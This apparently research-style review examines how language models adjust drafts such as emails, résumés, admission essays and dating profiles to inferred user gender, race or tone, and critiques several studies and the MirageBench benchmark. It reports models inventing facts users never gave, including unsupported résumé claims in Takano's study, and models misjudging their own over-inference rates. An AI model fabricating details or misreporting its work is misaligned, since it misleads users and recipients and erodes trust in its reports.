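The follow-up tentatively explains its results by suggesting that post-training may have changed when stereotypes can affect an answer without removing them. Post-training would block them where using gender, race or class looks like discrimination, as in salary or medical advice, but allow them where the same behavior looks like catering to someone's taste, as with books, gifts and holidays.

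A simpler explanation, which doesn't require a rule about discrimination, is that some requests leave more room for a guess. The going rate for a job limits what a model can sensibly say about salary, while "looking for a book recommendation" gives it only the writer's style to go on. This would also explain the results for stories in OpenAI's study and for science questions in the political one.

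Career recommendations help separate the two explanations because they are open-ended but would look bad if they varied with the user's gender. The follow-up lists them among the requests that inferred identity barely affected, which favors its own explanation. But it gives few details, and its tests differed in several ways at once. The salary test varied class through several turns of conversation, while the book test varied gender through writing style. A better experiment would try every cue with every request, so that the emoji user also asks about salary and the Aspen user also asks for a book.

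Some evidence goes against the hypothesis. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports effects in the areas that post-training should protect. Models applied different standards of care to people of different ethnicities with the same symptoms, and recommended lower salaries to non-White applicants than to White ones. They also recommended higher salaries to women than to men, the opposite of the follow-up's result in small models. Newer models may have improved, or the 2026 tests may have been too small to detect such differences. The $2,500 gap in Gemini's salary advice looks negligible next to the inferred incomes, but it is larger than the biggest gap between groups that Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues found in real conversations.

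The line between discrimination and taste isn't always clear either. American cities have a long history of confining minorities to certain areas, so adapting a neighborhood suggestion to a user's race can be discrimination even if it looks like a matter of taste. The models of 2024 did adapt these suggestions to race. Checking whether the newest models still do would be a good test of which adaptations they treat as discrimination.

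To show that post-training teaches models when to act on a guess about the user and when to ignore it, researchers would have to test one model before and after that training. Eloundou and colleagues did this, and rates of stereotyping fell in every task they compared, including stories and restaurant suggestions. The reduction looks general rather than selective, but they counted only harmful stereotypes, so they would have missed any harmless adjustments to taste that survived.

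### Which side a draft falls on

Writing a bio or a dating profile doesn't look like a task where a model could discriminate, and the request leaves the model plenty to guess. Both explanations therefore predict that the guess will affect the text. A job application is a mixed case, because lowering the salary request for a woman would plainly be discrimination, but giving her application a warmer tone or a different reason for wanting the job might seem like personalization.

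The distinction also works less well for drafts than for advice, because in a draft even a harmless guess about taste becomes a claim about the user.

The 66 tasks in OpenAI's study include drafting professional emails, résumés, cover letters, recommendation letters and performance reviews. In the models newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo, all of these tasks stayed below the 1% mark. A finer comparison of GPT-4o-mini's answers found small differences in style. GPT-4o judged the recommendation letter written for a user with a woman's name more personal in tone in 52.7% of pairs, and the performance review written for a user with a man's name more formal in 52.4%, where 50% would mean no difference. Some of these users may have been asking for letters about themselves, to pass on to a referee. These figures are only suggestive, because GPT-4o's judgments of style often differed from people's.

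The study varied only the name, so it couldn't detect the effects of topic or writing style, although a user's phrasing can also change an email. The 2026 tests varied style and topic on the newest models, but their prompts asked for advice and suggestions, not for text to send under the user's name.

Drafts can also include details the user never gave, even when harmful stereotypes are rare. In the public data that OpenAI drew on, one user asked for a short bio of someone who loves reading. For Kimberly, the model wrote "a cherished friend to fellow book lovers", and for James it wrote "his lifelong quest for knowledge". On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 is a clear harmful stereotype, GPT-4o rated the pair 0.94 and human raters gave it 0.10. The human raters may well be right that neither line does any harm. But the user had mentioned neither friends nor a quest for knowledge, and one pair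 of drafts can't show whether the name determined which detail the model made up.

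## What changes in emails, applications and essays drafted for different users

Van Koevering and Field varied the user's phrasing instead of the name. They compared many pairs of drafts of the kinds of text people send at work.

The researchers took 427 real requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Of these, 200 were for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters. GPT-4 rewrote each request in two styles, which the researchers based on earlier studies of how women and men write on average.

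The women-style version has more hedges ("maybe", "sort of"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives ("lovely") and collective words ("we", "our"). The men-style version omits the hedges and tag questions, uses "I" more than "we" and has plainer adjectives. Many men write in the first style and many women in the second, so the labels describe only the phrasing.

### Two versions of one request

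One WildChat user had done most of a homework assignment correctly but got no credit, and wanted help writing to the professor. The men-style rewrite of the request begins "I need to email my professor about an issue with my homework grade." The women-style rewrite includes "Could you perhaps guide me on how to write an email to our professor", and the problem is a "slight issue".

Three people compared 60 rewrites with the originals, and a majority judged that 57 still asked for the same thing. The content can still shift, as in the homework example, where a request for guidance may get advice along with the draft, and a slight issue calls for a milder email.

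Another user wanted a cover letter for a sailing instructor. The original prompt doesn't give the instructor's gender, but the women-style rewrite uses "her" and includes a request for a letter that sounds "more engaging". This was partly by design, because the instructions told GPT-4 to use more pronouns, including "she" and "her". So at least some of the pairs differ in more than phrasing.

The rewrites also use far more of these features than people normally do. The women-style email requests averaged nine hedges each and the men-style ones about three, while only about 5% of full-sentence WildChat prompts contained any. Three raters scored how realistic the prompts seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. Real prompts averaged 4.37, men-style rewrites 4.33 and women-style rewrites 3.35, so the experiment compares ordinary-sounding requests with slightly odd ones.

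### Plainer and less formal drafts

Van Koevering and Field sent both versions to GPT-4, Gemma 2 27B, Mistral 7B and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, all far behind the leading assistants of late 2026. They measured the length of each response, the variety of its words and their average length. They also used two standard readability formulas. One is the Flesch Reading Ease score, which is higher for easier text:

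206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

The other formula combines the same two quantities into a US school grade. For formality they used a score that compares types of word, each counted as a percentage of the text:

F = (nouns + adjectives + prepositions + articles − pronouns − verbs − adverbs − interjections + 100) / 2

GPT-4 wrote shorter, easier-to-read emails with shorter words in response to women-style requests. The other models' emails and most of the job applications showed the same general pattern of plainer language. The pattern was weakest in the resignation letters and in Mistral's job applications, where at least half of the measures showed no significant difference. The study had only 27 pairs of resignation letters, so it could have missed a moderate effect in them.

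GPT-4's emails used a greater variety of words when the request was women-style, although Van Koevering and Field expected these drafts to be simpler. They measured variety as the number of different words divided by the total, a ratio that tends to fall as a text gets longer, so these emails may have scored higher because they were shorter.

The three measures also overlap, because average word length is closely related to syllables per word, which both readability formulas use. A draft with shorter words will usually score as plainer on all three, so their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

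The table gives the style scores for GPT-4's responses. Clout, scored from 0 to 100, measures how much confident wording outweighs tentative wording.

| Document | Formality, women-style / men-style | Clout, women-style / men-style |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 60.2 / 63.1 | 15.8 / 14.3 |
| Job application | 66.0 / 67.7 | 38.4 / 35.2 |
| Resignation letter | 59.7 / 61.0 | 47.7 / 40.1 |

The differences in formality are significant for emails and job applications. For resignation letters, Van Koevering and Field give a p-value of 0.033 in one place and 0.239 in another, possibly from two different tests, so it is unclear whether that difference is significant. Drafts for the women-style requests were no less confident, at least as measured by clout. Their clout scores were all higher, but none of the differences is significant.

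Part of the formality gap may come from text outside the drafts. In the example Van Koevering and Field print, the response to "Let's compose an email together" opens with "I'd be happy to help you compose an email" and two more short sentences before the draft. Such sentences contain many pronouns and verbs, which lower the formality score. The researchers don't describe removing them, and a user who copies only the draft wouldn't send them.

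It's also debatable whether plainer writing is worse, since much advice on writing emails recommends short words. In a small side test, GPT-4 read 105 pairs of job applications and resignation letters and judged which author was more competent. It called 67 pairs a tie and chose the men-style draft 25 times and the women-style draft 11 times. Its choices for "smarter" were similar, and those for "more senior" and "more powerful" were closer to even. Van Koevering and Field treat these results as preliminary because the run was incomplete and GPT-4 judged each pair only once.

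### Are the models just copying the request?

A hedged, chatty request may get a chatty answer just because the model matches its tone. To check this, Van Koevering and Field tried to predict each measure of the response from the same measure of the request. The request's readability explained 8% of the variation in the response's readability (R²) for emails and 25% for job applications. For formality in emails, the figure was 8% in one table but 3.7% in the paper's text. They conclude that mirroring can't account for the differences.

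A low R² doesn't rule out that mirroring the request's tone explains the whole gap. Suppose mirroring makes emails for men-style requests three points more formal, which is about the size of the gap the study found. If differences in topic also move emails about 10 points from their average, mirroring explains the entire gap but only about 2% of the variation. A better test would put the request's formality and its style into one regression and see whether style still mattered.

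Some of the injected features also reappeared in the responses. Emails written for women-style requests contained 1.5 hedges on average, compared with 1.0 for men-style requests, and job applications contained about twice as many collective words. The features did not carry over into resignation letters. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, the four counted features explained only part of the differences, and only for a few measures, though a casual tone involves much more than those four features.

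Politeness is the best evidence that the models don't simply copy the style of a request into the draft. The women-style requests had 7 to 60 times as many politeness markers as the men-style ones, yet the drafts were equally polite. Van Koevering and Field suggest that the models match politeness to the type of document, and that developers could train them to do the same with formality.

### Adding a name

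In a further experiment, the researchers added an instruction such as "Sign off as Mary" to both versions of each request, using the ten most common women's and men's names in the 1990 US census. If phrasing matters because it suggests a woman, a woman's name should have a similar effect. The table shows averages for GPT-4.

| Measure | Women-style, woman's name | Women-style, man's name | Men-style, woman's name | Men-style, man's name |
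|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, words | 193 | 210 | 212 | 212 |
| Email, reading ease | 52.4 | 53.7 | 51.0 | 51.7 |
| Email, school grade | 9.6 | 9.6 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Application, words | 281 | 287 | 285 | 283 |
| Application, reading ease | 34.2 | 34.4 | 31.0 | 30.4 |
| Application, school grade | 13.4 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| Resignation letter, reading ease | 48.9 | 50.2 | 47.2 | 47.9 |

The name didn't significantly affect any measure. The phrasing again affected readability and grade level in emails and job applications, but not in resignation letters. This time it didn't significantly affect length in any of the three. The abstract's claim that women-style requests get shorter responses therefore has weaker support than the claim that they get plainer language.

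The effects in the table are also small. The two styles differ by about a third of a school grade for emails and just under half a grade for job applications, which would be hard to notice in any single draft. Van Koevering and Field nevertheless call the effects large.

### What the probes and patches add

Van Koevering and Field then trained linear probes on Llama-3.2-3B's activations, averaged over all the tokens of each prompt. A probe distinguished women-style from men-style requests with 98.8% accuracy at layer 5 of 28, and the accuracy was nearly as high for prompts with only women's or only men's names. A probe for the gender of the sign-off name reached 71.7% accuracy, also at layer 5.

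The first number is weak evidence about gender, because a program that counted "maybe" and "isn't it" would probably do about as well. Garg's objection to probes applies here too. The gap between the two probes is also unsurprising, because the phrasing is spread across the whole request, while the name is usually one token and has almost no effect on the average.

The probe for phrasing performed at chance on the token embeddings, the model's input before any layer has processed it. This is strange, because an average of embeddings works much like a word count, which should easily separate nine hedges from three. Something may have gone wrong with that measurement.

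The researchers then patched activations from men-style requests into their women-style counterparts, one layer at a time. They measured how much the model's probabilities for the next token changed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(token) × log(p(token) / q(token))

The average was about 6.5 in the earliest layers and still 5.4 at layer 22. Van Koevering and Field take this as evidence that phrasing acts on the output mainly through the early layers. But the patch carries over everything in the other request, including any change of content, as when an "issue" became a "slight issue". Patching the earliest layers is close to giving the model a different prompt. To isolate the effect of phrasing, they would have needed a control that patches between two rewrites in the same style. And if the measured token is the first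 one of the response, the change may only be whether the response opens with "I'd be happy to help" or "Subject:".

The abstract and the analysis also disagree about how names relate to phrasing. In the abstract, Van Koevering and Field write that the model encodes both in the same representational space, which suggests a shared mechanism. In the analysis, they write that the two lie in "largely orthogonal subspaces". If that is right, the model handles names and phrasing mostly separately, and moving the activations along the direction for phrasing leaves the reading for names largely unchanged.

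Neither claim has much support. The two probes peak at the same layer, but one layer holds thousands of numbers and can represent many unrelated things. A direct check would compare the probes' weights:

cos θ = (w_phrasing · w_name) / (‖w_phrasing‖ × ‖w_name‖)

A value near 1 or −1 would mean that the model uses nearly the same direction for both, and a value near 0 would mean that it uses separate directions. Training a probe on phrasing and testing it on names would also help. The researchers don't report this value or the results of such a test.

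Steering the model moderately toward the women-style end of the phrasing direction at layer 5 made its own output hesitant, with phrases like "I'm not sure if" and "I think you're probably". A moderate push toward the men-style end caused formatting errors, and stronger pushes in either direction produced repeated words. This is consistent with the direction representing hedging. If it represented a guess that the user is a woman, the content written for her would probably change too, but a few samples of text can't rule out such a guess.

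### Gender or tone?

Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may use phrasing as a proxy for gender and then produce stereotyped drafts. The main evidence against this is their own name test, in which the name "Mary" had no measurable effect, even though it is a much clearer sign of a woman than the word "maybe".

A more likely explanation is that the model adapts to the user's tone without copying it word for word. It may infer from a tentative, chatty request that the user wants a plain and relaxed email. This would still be implicit personalization, since the user never asked for that style, but the inferred trait would be a preference for informality. Most of the results fit this explanation, including the null result for names and the hesitant output under steering, though the unchanged politeness fits less well.

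Real prompts are also weak evidence of gender. Janzen, Eroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review*, collected conversations in which 15 men and 13 women asked chatbots for help with programming. The women hedged more, mostly with modal verbs, and wrote "can you" more often, but both groups preferred indirect requests to commands. A classifier trained on these prompts correctly identified the writer's gender for 62% of prompts from a second group of users. Always answering "male" would have been right for 58% of them.

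Janzen and colleagues also wrote artificial prompts with stereotyped adjectives, about clarity and collaboration for women and about performance and efficiency for men. The "female" prompts produced longer code that scored as easier to maintain. A model would produce the same difference if it followed the adjectives as instructions, without associating them with gender.

If the cause is tone, the effect could still disadvantage women as a group, because they more often use the phrasing that gets plainer drafts. The size of the disadvantage depends on how often people write this way. In a made-up example, 8% of women's requests and 4% of men's are as hedged as the rewrites, and this phrasing lowers an email's formality by 2.9 points. Emails drafted for women would then average only about 0.12 points less formal than those drafted for men. Anyone who always writes this way, regardless of gender,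 would get emails that are 2.9 points less formal.

Testing more versions of the requests would help distinguish between the explanations. One version could keep the women-style phrasing but add "I'm a man". A second could use a casual style more typical of men, such as "hey man, need a quick email to my boss". If the second version also produces plainer drafts, the model is probably responding to informality.

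### Admission essays with and without an identity

*Poor Alignment and Steerability of Large Language Models* (2025), by Jinsook Lee and colleagues, tests how stating an applicant's identity, the most direct kind of cue, changes the college admission essays that models write. The researchers compared essays by 30,000 applicants to a selective American university with essays that models generated from the same question, either alone or with demographic information about each applicant. The comparisons covered sex, race, location and whether the applicant would be the first in their family to attend college.

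The generated essays differed from the human ones in their words and sentences, whichever model or method of analysis the researchers used. Adding the demographic information did very little to make an essay resemble those by real applicants from the same group. Essays generated with and without that information were more similar to each other than either kind was to the human essays.

This result could mean that the models ignored the identity, or that they wrote a caricature, which also would not resemble the group's actual essays. But a caricature should have made the two kinds of generated essay differ from each other, and they were similar. The default voice therefore seems to have affected the language much more than any stereotype did.

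The findings may not apply to content, since two essays can have similar vocabulary and sentence structure even if one is about a grandmother's cooking and the other about a robotics club. The models were also given only the applicants' demographics, while the applicants could write about anything that had happened to them. Someone who gives an assistant two pages of notes may get an essay that sounds more like their own. The study does show that giving a model only demographic details, such as "I'm a first-generation student from Texas", is a poor way to get such an essay.

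### Letters about other people and résumés for oneself

Earlier research on names mostly concerned text about a third person. *"Kelly is a warm person, Joseph is a role model"*, a 2023 paper by Wan, Pu and colleagues, examined reference letters written by models. According to Van Koevering and Field, the letters for men's names showed more agency and leadership potential than those for women's names. The models are now several generations old, and the person described in a reference letter is normally not the user.

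Models may rely less on stereotypes when writing as someone than when writing about them. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), models played recruiters who rated candidates against job postings. Assertive, achievement-focused wording in a posting lowered the ratings of women but not of men. This effect disappeared when the models played job seekers and judged their own interest in the postings. This is only indirect evidence, because judging a posting differs from drafting an application.

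The recipient can affect the text too. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports that models used more emotional and polite language in persuasive messages aimed at women, and more direct language in those aimed at men. A study of how the user affects emails therefore has to keep both the recipient and the request fixed.

*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (Leininger, Veit and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of names more directly, using German résumés. The researchers took 30 real profiles from a job-matching service, with all identifying details removed, and combined each with 40 names. Half of the names were women's, and half were typically Turkish instead of German. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and several Qwen 3 models each wrote 1,200 résumés. The researchers then deleted the names, merged the male and female forms of job titles, and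 trained a classifier to predict the gender of the deleted name from the remaining words.

| Model | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for German or Turkish name |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 52.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 67.0% | 50.0% |

Chance is 50% in both columns, so the names affected the text, at least for gender. This doesn't contradict the null result for sign-off names, because averages such as reading ease can stay the same while individual words change.

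A few words accounted for most of the signal about the user's gender. All three models used *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a skilled worker or specialist, more often for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini preferred *Fachmann*, literally "specialist man", and Gemini preferred *Profi*, or "pro". Leininger and colleagues had merged *Fachmann* with its female form *Fachfrau*, but kept *Fachkraft* separate. If a model writes *Fachmann* for a man but avoids *Fachfrau* for a woman, the neutral word still indicates that the user is a woman.

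In GPT-4o-mini, this seems to reflect German grammar more than a stereotype about women's abilities. Qwen's résumés were somewhat more stereotyped, mentioning sports and being "goal-oriented" more often for men. But when the researchers compared all the résumés with standard lists of assertive and communal words, they found no consistent difference between the genders. The profiles supplied the qualifications, and every applicant was 40 years old, so the models had little of substance to guess.

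### Younger careers for women's names

A résumé request that supplies only a name and an occupation leaves the model much more to fill in. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) asked GPT-4o mini for such résumés in 54 occupations, including astronaut, poet and schoolteacher. They used 16 women's and 16 men's names and repeated each pairing of name and occupation 20 times, which gave 34,560 résumés. The women's and men's names were similar in popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest.

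Each request required a date of birth, a graduation date, years of relevant experience and a list of skills, all of which the model had to make up. On average, it made applicants with women's names 1.6 years younger than those with men's names in the same occupation, with graduation dates 1.3 years later and 0.9 fewer years of experience.

Guilbeault and colleagues also generated 2,700 résumés without a name. Compared with the applicants in these, those given women's names were younger and less experienced, and those given men's names were older and more experienced. The same pattern appeared when the researchers gave no name but asked the model to state the applicant's gender. The men it invented were 1.3 years older than the women.

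This design separates stereotypes from plain invention better than a single draft could. Every birth date in the experiment is invented, but the 1.6-year gap depends on the gender the name suggests. The stereotype is wrong even on average, because there is no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce in US census data.

When the researchers had the model score the résumés from 1 to 100, older applicants scored higher, especially men. Each additional year of age added only about 0.04 points on average, so the 1.6-year gap would change a score by less than a tenth of a point. At the youngest ages, women's résumés scored higher than men's.

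GPT-4o mini wrote all of these résumés and some of the German ones, but the name's effect varied greatly. It mainly changed the choice of a noun when the profile supplied the facts, whereas it changed the applicant's age and career when the request gave only an occupation. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the studies also differ in language and in what they measured, but it fits the idea that a guess has more influence when the user provides less information.

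A real applicant would notice a wrong date of birth immediately but could more easily miss a slightly low figure for years of experience, especially if they had listed several overlapping jobs and left the model to add up the years.

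## How a draft fills in facts the user never gave

GPT-4o mini had to make up a birth date for each of those résumés because the request required one. Most requests let a model omit what it doesn't know. A dating profile, for example, doesn't need to mention the user's taste in furniture. Drafts include such details anyway, and simple probability shows how a guess about the user's group can lead a model to add them.

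### From a likely group to a written detail

The chance that a detail is true of a user depends on which groups the user may belong to and on how common the detail is in each:

p(detail | cues) = Σ p(detail | group) × p(group | cues)

Suppose the cues make a model 70% sure that a user belongs to a group in which 60% of people like camping, compared with 20% of everyone else. The chance that this user likes camping is

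0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.48

so the user is slightly more likely not to. A model that wrote only what was probably true would leave camping out. But if it first settles on the group and then fills in what members are like, it treats the 70% as a certainty. Camping is now 60% likely, and the profile says "I love camping."

Camping appears in every draft because the model takes the most likely option at each step. If it instead picked the group at random with the right odds, and then the hobby in the same way, camping would appear in 48% of drafts, which is the right share. Each of those drafts would still state as fact something with only about an even chance of being true. Real models fall somewhere between these two methods, and training on human feedback seems to push them toward the most likely option.

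A first guess can also make the next one more likely, because the model's own words become part of the text it continues. If the model treats "I love camping" as evidence about the user, the probability that the user belongs to the group rises from 70% to 0.42 / 0.48, or 87.5%. A second hobby with the same figures then has a probability of 55%, although the user has said nothing new.

Suppose the draft includes five such traits, each true of 60% of the group and independent of the others. Only 7.8% of members (0.6⁵) have all five, so the draft gets at least one trait wrong for the other 92%. This happens even though all five together is the most common combination (only 5.2% have four particular traits but not the fifth). In reality, people who camp are also more likely to hike, and such links would raise the 7.8%, but never above 60%.

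### How accurate the group beliefs are

The camping example assumes that the model has the right percentages for each group. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested this with two large surveys, one of Americans and one covering 63 countries. They gave four models the demographics of real respondents and asked how each person would answer a question. They then measured how much of the variation in the answers came from differences between groups:

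η² = variation between groups / total variation

The value ranges from 0, where knowing someone's group tells you nothing about their answer, to 1, where it tells you everything. Political views explain about 10% of the real variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures are 1.5% and up to 67%. These are extreme cases, and the typical overstatement was about 3 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model and survey. The larger models weren't reliably better.

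A model that always chooses the likeliest answer can greatly exaggerate the difference between groups, even if its estimates are accurate. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another equally large group agree with a statement. Group membership then explains 1% of the variation in answers. If a model gave each group's most common answer every time, membership would explain 100%. When the researchers instead asked models for a probability for every possible answer, the overall spread of answers came much closer to the real one. But the models still exaggerated the differences between groups, so their estimates for the groups must be inaccurate too.

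One possible reason is that a model describes a group by what sets it apart. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) finds that models describing American political groups exaggerate toward a group's most distinctive position, even when that is far from its most common one. If, for example, 10% of a group kept bees and 1% of other people did, beekeeping would be ten times as common in the group but still a bad guess about any one member.

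Models don't apply their stereotypes about groups in every task, though. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) asked people and two small models what abstract art and inkblots brought to mind. They then tested whether a classifier could use the words alone to distinguish Republicans from Democrats.

| Respondent | Own associations | Predictions about each party |
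|---|---|---|
| People | 49.3% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.5% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 64.0% | 79.3% |

For its "own" associations, each model had instructions such as "You are a Republican". GPT-4o mini's answers then revealed nothing about the party. When it had to predict what Republicans and Democrats would see, it produced sharp differences that real members of the parties don't show. (Both models did give stereotyped answers when told that they were introverts or extroverts.)

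A draft resembles both tasks. It is written in the first person, but the model is also predicting what somebody else would say. We can't tell from the inkblot experiment which matters more in a dating profile, so stereotyped beliefs about a group don't necessarily lead to a stereotyped draft.

### Writing as a member of a group

When a model writes as a member of a group, its text is usually less varied than what the group's members write. The largest comparison is by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They asked 3,200 people open questions, such as what it is like to be a woman in America or what they thought about immigration. Four models from 2023 answered the same questions from the perspective of each of 16 groups.

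The models' answers were less varied than those of real participants for nearly every group and on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, a hundred answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three. Asked about life as a non-binary person, the models repeatedly described others ignoring their pronouns, whereas one real participant wrote about using both he/him and they/them.

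Wang and colleagues blame the training objective, cross-entropy, because it rewards a model for predicting likely text. This can't be the whole explanation. If 60% of a group would give a certain answer, and the model gives that answer a probability q, its average loss is

−0.6 × log(q) − 0.4 × log(1 − q)

This is lowest when q is 0.6, so the objective rewards the right spread of answers rather than a single typical one. A more likely cause is later training that concentrates probability on a few answers, which the paper suggests for the GPT models. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random, didn't fix the problem, because GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied as people's.

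Models may learn about a group from outsiders, because outsiders often write the text that mentions it, while members seldom mention that they belong to it when writing about other things. To test whether this matters, the researchers in the same experiment had people imitate groups they didn't belong to. For non-binary people and people with impaired vision, the models' answers tended to be closer to these imitations than to what members wrote. When one model wrote an opinion on immigration as someone with impaired vision, it began with regret at being unable to "visually observe the nuances" of the border. Using a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man" often brought the answers closer to those of real members, perhaps because people's names appear on what they write.

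*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reports that models' self-descriptions were less varied when they wrote as non-binary people than when they wrote as members of other groups. Their self-descriptions as men were among the most varied.

In *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias*, Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli (2025) looked for a subtler sign of stereotyping. People tend to describe someone in more abstract language when that person behaves as their group is expected to. The researchers had six open models write about, for example, a German who is always on time, one who isn't and one who hates mice. The models wrote as a general assistant or as one of 11 characters, such as a socialist or a baby boomer.

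The characters changed the wording but barely changed how abstract the texts were, even when a "millennial" was writing about millennials. The texts described the punctual German in much the same kind of language as the German who hates mice. Sommerauer and colleagues conclude that all the texts are stereotyped. But their theory predicts different language for expected and unexpected behavior, and they found almost no difference, so a default voice explains the result at least as well. A default voice would also fit the admission essays, which hardly changed with the applicant's identity.

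The human texts in this study are also a poor baseline for judging narrowness. They are short Reddit comments in which people describe themselves, and they scored about the same as the models' texts on one of the two main measures.

### Three facts and six requests

These studies name the group or ask the model to play a member of it. Sun and colleagues instead gave the model only a few remarks from a user and a text to write. Their benchmark, MirageBench, contains 150 fictional users, each with a profile of 15 attributes. The model sees three statements, which usually reveal the user's job and one or two hobbies. A third of the users fit common stereotypes, a third defy them and a third are neutral. One who defies them, Derek Park, teaches kindergarten, has just knitted a scarf for his girlfriend and can deadlift 500 pounds.

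Twelve models wrote each user a dating profile and a letter of recommendation, planned a weekend trip, chose a birthday gift, described the user's home and guessed what stresses the user most. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, split the answers into 143,616 claims and labeled each one as grounded, reasonable, stereotype or fabricated.

To check the judge, one person labeled 400 of the claims without seeing its labels. The two agreed on 89.8% of them. Some of that would happen by luck, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

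κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The sample had 100 claims from each of the judge's categories, so chance agreement was 25%. Agreement corrected for chance (κ) was 0.863, where 1 is perfect. On the simpler question of whether a claim was over-inference at all, raw agreement was 95% (κ = 0.900).

The judge and the person disagreed most often about whether a detail was a stereotype or a fabrication. In one case, the user knits and improvises on the piano, and the draft placed them in coffee houses. The judge called this a stereotype, while the person called it pure invention.

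The human annotator also rejected 14 of the 100 claims that the judge had accepted as reasonable. If that pattern holds for the full set, the average over-inference rate should be roughly 45%, rather than the judge's 41.6%. One annotator is weak evidence, but the judge doesn't seem too harsh by the benchmark's own rules.

The table gives each model's results as percentages of its claims. The last column is the model's own estimate, which it made by labeling the claims in its answers.

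| Model | Stereotype | Fabricated | Over-inference | Own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 9.3 | 39.4 | 48.7 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 10.7 | 34.7 | 45.4 | 40.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.1 | 38.0 | 45.1 | 20.1 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 10.3 | 34.3 | 44.6 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 11.8 | 32.7 | 44.5 | 45.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 12.5 | 30.6 | 43.1 | 58.2 |
| Gemini-3-flash | 12.8 | 28.3 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
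| GLM-5.1 | 12.2 | 28.0 | 40.2 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.4 | 29.0 | 38.5 | 46.4 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 8.6 | 29.0 | 37.6 | 49.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.7 | 24.7 | 35.4 | 41.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.3 | 23.8 | 35.1 | 43.2 |
| Mean | 10.5 | 31.1 | 41.6 | 40.1 |

Drafts were unfaithful mainly because models invented details, which they did about three times as often as they stereotyped. The best models did better than the worst only because they invented less. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, made up far fewer claims than Qwen3-8B but stereotyped slightly more.

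Some of the invented facts may still depend on the user's group, because the judge could only call a claim a stereotype if it recognized the claim's association with that group.

Over-inference was 44.8% for users who fit stereotypes, 43.9% for neutral users and 37.0% for users who defy stereotypes. Sun and colleagues take the lower rate for the last group as evidence that stereotypes affect what the models write. The models never saw the full profiles, and the labels don't depend on those profiles, so the difference must come from the three facts. Derek's facts don't point to any one group, which makes p(group | cues) lower for every group. But they are also unusual enough to give a model plenty to write about, which could reduce over-inference without involving stereotypes.

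The rate of stereotyped claims was 12.7% for users who fit stereotypes and 7.6% for users who defy them. The rate of fabricated claims differed less, at 32.1% and 29.4%, so most fabrication seems to happen regardless of who the user is.

### What the genre demands

The kind of text matters more than the choice of model. The next table shows the share of claims with each label across all 12 models.

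| Request | Over-inference | Stereotype | Fabricated | Reasonable | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of home | 57.8 | 19.8 | 38.0 | 27.2 | 15.0 |
| Letter of recommendation | 48.2 | 7.8 | 40.4 | 39.8 | 12.0 |
| Source of stress | 39.8 | 9.1 | 30.7 | 38.2 | 22.0 |
| Weekend trip | 38.7 | 10.2 | 28.5 | 35.3 | 26.0 |
| Dating profile | 28.5 | 4.5 | 24.0 | 37.5 | 34.0 |
| Birthday gift | 27.0 | 8.8 | 18.3 | 32.9 | 40.0 |

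Stereotypes were most common in the descriptions of homes. The users had said almost nothing about where they live, so a model often had only their job to build on, whereas a birthday gift can follow directly from a stated hobby. Letters of recommendation contained the most invented details but few stereotypes, probably because a job title doesn't suggest any particular achievements.

The dating profile had the fewest stereotypes, though it looks like an obvious place for them. This is probably because profiles are mostly about hobbies and personality, and users had mentioned their hobbies. A model can fill the rest with lines that suit anyone.

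The dating profile is the only text written in the user's voice, and the letter is the only other one meant for someone else to read. Profiles averaged about 11 claims, of which two or three were invented, and there was one stereotyped claim for every two profiles. Letters averaged about 15 claims, of which six were invented and one was stereotyped.

The prompts probably raised all of these numbers. Every request told the model to "be specific and personalized", and the request for a letter added "Make it convincing." A model given only three facts can hardly follow either instruction without making something up. Real users do ask for convincing letters, but many also attach a résumé the model can draw on.

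A model may invent facts even when the user supplies real ones. Takano (2026), in *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 improve ten fictional résumés for particular job advertisements. The prompt neither encouraged nor forbade additions. Of the 60 results, 58 contained at least one claim the original résumé didn't support, and the average was 6.8 such claims. The original résumés had no names, and the model made one up in six cases.

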